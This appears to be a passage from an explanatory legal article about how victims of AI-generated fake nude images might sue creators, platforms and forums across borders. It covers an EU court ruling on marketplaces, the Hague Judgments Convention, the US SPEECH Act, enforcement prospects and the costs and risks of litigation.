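A marketplace cannot use the EU's legal protection for hosts to avoid these duties. The Romanian court still has to decide whether to award the woman compensation.

The judges treated the advertisement as sensitive data even though it was false and used real photographs, so a fake nude should qualify too. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) argue that the reasoning could extend to any platform that earns money from posts containing personal data. If they are right, victims in the EU could seek damages from a social network even if it removed a picture promptly, because the network should never have published it.

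Courts may well not go that far. A marketplace can hold an advertisement for a few hours while it checks who placed it, but a social network would have to examine an enormous number of posts before anyone saw them. EU law also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything. The ruling does not bind English courts, but they may take it into account. It would make little difference to the hidden forum, because the operator is unlikely to check anyone's consent.

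### Will another country honour the judgment?

A judgment from one EU member state takes effect in the others, which have few grounds for refusing it. If a French court awarded the woman in Lyon €50,000, she could enforce it against the creator's savings in Dublin without suing again. Since Brexit, the woman in Manchester no longer has that advantage.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention partly replaced it, and has applied between the United Kingdom and the EU, except Denmark, since 1 July 2025. But the convention excludes defamation and privacy, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to accept judgments without review of merit* (2024) notes. A negotiating paper from the HCCH, the organisation behind the convention, explains that supporters of the privacy exclusion wanted to avoid disputes over balancing privacy against the public interest. Some delegations worried that "privacy" was too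 vague.

She could try to avoid the exclusion by suing for harassment or a breach of data protection law, but that would probably fail for another reason. Where the defendant lives elsewhere and has not taken part in the case, the convention covers awards for personal wrongs only if the wrong caused death, physical injury or damage to property, and the defendant acted in the country that gave the judgment. Neither condition is met here, because the creator caused distress and acted in Dublin. A claim under Denmark's likeness right could also fall under the exclusion for intellectual property if courts treat the right as a form of copyright.

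Without a treaty, Irish and Hong Kong courts use older rules, under which they enforce a foreign award of money if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or agreed to its court's authority. Defending the claim counts as agreeing, so a creator with good legal advice would ignore the English case.

The United States is outside the convention, and most states have their own laws on foreign judgments. The federal SPEECH Act restricts the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments, including those on similar claims that false speech caused emotional distress or showed someone in a false light. A claim about a fake nude could easily fall under the Act, even if it had been brought in England as a privacy claim. The woman would then have to show that English law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or that an American court would also have found the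 defendant liable. She might be able to show this against someone who had posted a realistic fake nude, but Section 230 would be a serious obstacle if the defendant were a platform.

### Collecting an English award

If an English court awarded the Manchester woman £60,000 and none of the defendants took part in the case, her chances of collecting it would be roughly these:

| Defendant | Would courts in its own country enforce the award? | Where she might find money |
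|---|---|---|
| Dublin creator | Probably not | A bank account or property in England |
| Hong Kong company | Probably not | Payments that a firm in England owes it |
| Hidden forum | Nobody knows which country that is | Advertising or cryptocurrency income, if someone can trace it |

She would do much better to sue the creator in Ireland from the start. With an Irish judgment, she could pursue the creator's savings and perhaps part of their wages without asking a court to recognise a foreign judgment. If Irish prosecutors convict the creator first, the criminal court can order compensation, which could make her own lawsuit unnecessary.

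The Hong Kong company may have more money, but she has a weaker claim against it. It altered her photograph for a customer in Ireland, and she would have to persuade an English judge that British data protection law applied to the alteration. If she won, the court could order a payment processor in London to pay her the money the processor owed the company. Otherwise she would have to sue in Hong Kong, as Meta did, and pay lawyers there.

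She would probably never collect any money from a judgment against the forum. An injunction might still be useful, because she could show it to the forum's content delivery network or to a search engine as proof that a judge had found the picture unlawful.

### Is it worth suing?

A private suit is attractive because the victim controls it, even if the police give her case little priority. She can settle for what she wants most, such as an apology, a promise to delete every copy, or the name of the person who commissioned the picture.

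Cost is a serious objection. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, and legal aid is rarely available for such claims. The New Jersey teenager has help from a Yale Law School clinic, but most victims will not find similar help. Even a claimant who wins can spend more on lawyers in two or three countries than a creator with an ordinary salary could ever repay.

Suing can also expose a victim to more attention. xAI tried to force the women suing it over Grok's pictures to reveal their names. A California judge let them stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. English courts can protect a claimant's name, but the defendant will often learn it, and she may have to describe the picture and its effects in detail. British Columbia limits this exposure by banning publication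 of the victim's name and no longer requiring the tribunal to publish its decisions on damages.

Suing makes the most sense against a known person with a job or a home, in the country where they live. In January 2026, three Arizona women sued several men and companies in their state's courts over sexual videos made from the women's Instagram posts, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026). A claimant who sues an anonymous forum or a shell company could spend years and a lot of money to win a judgment that nobody pays.
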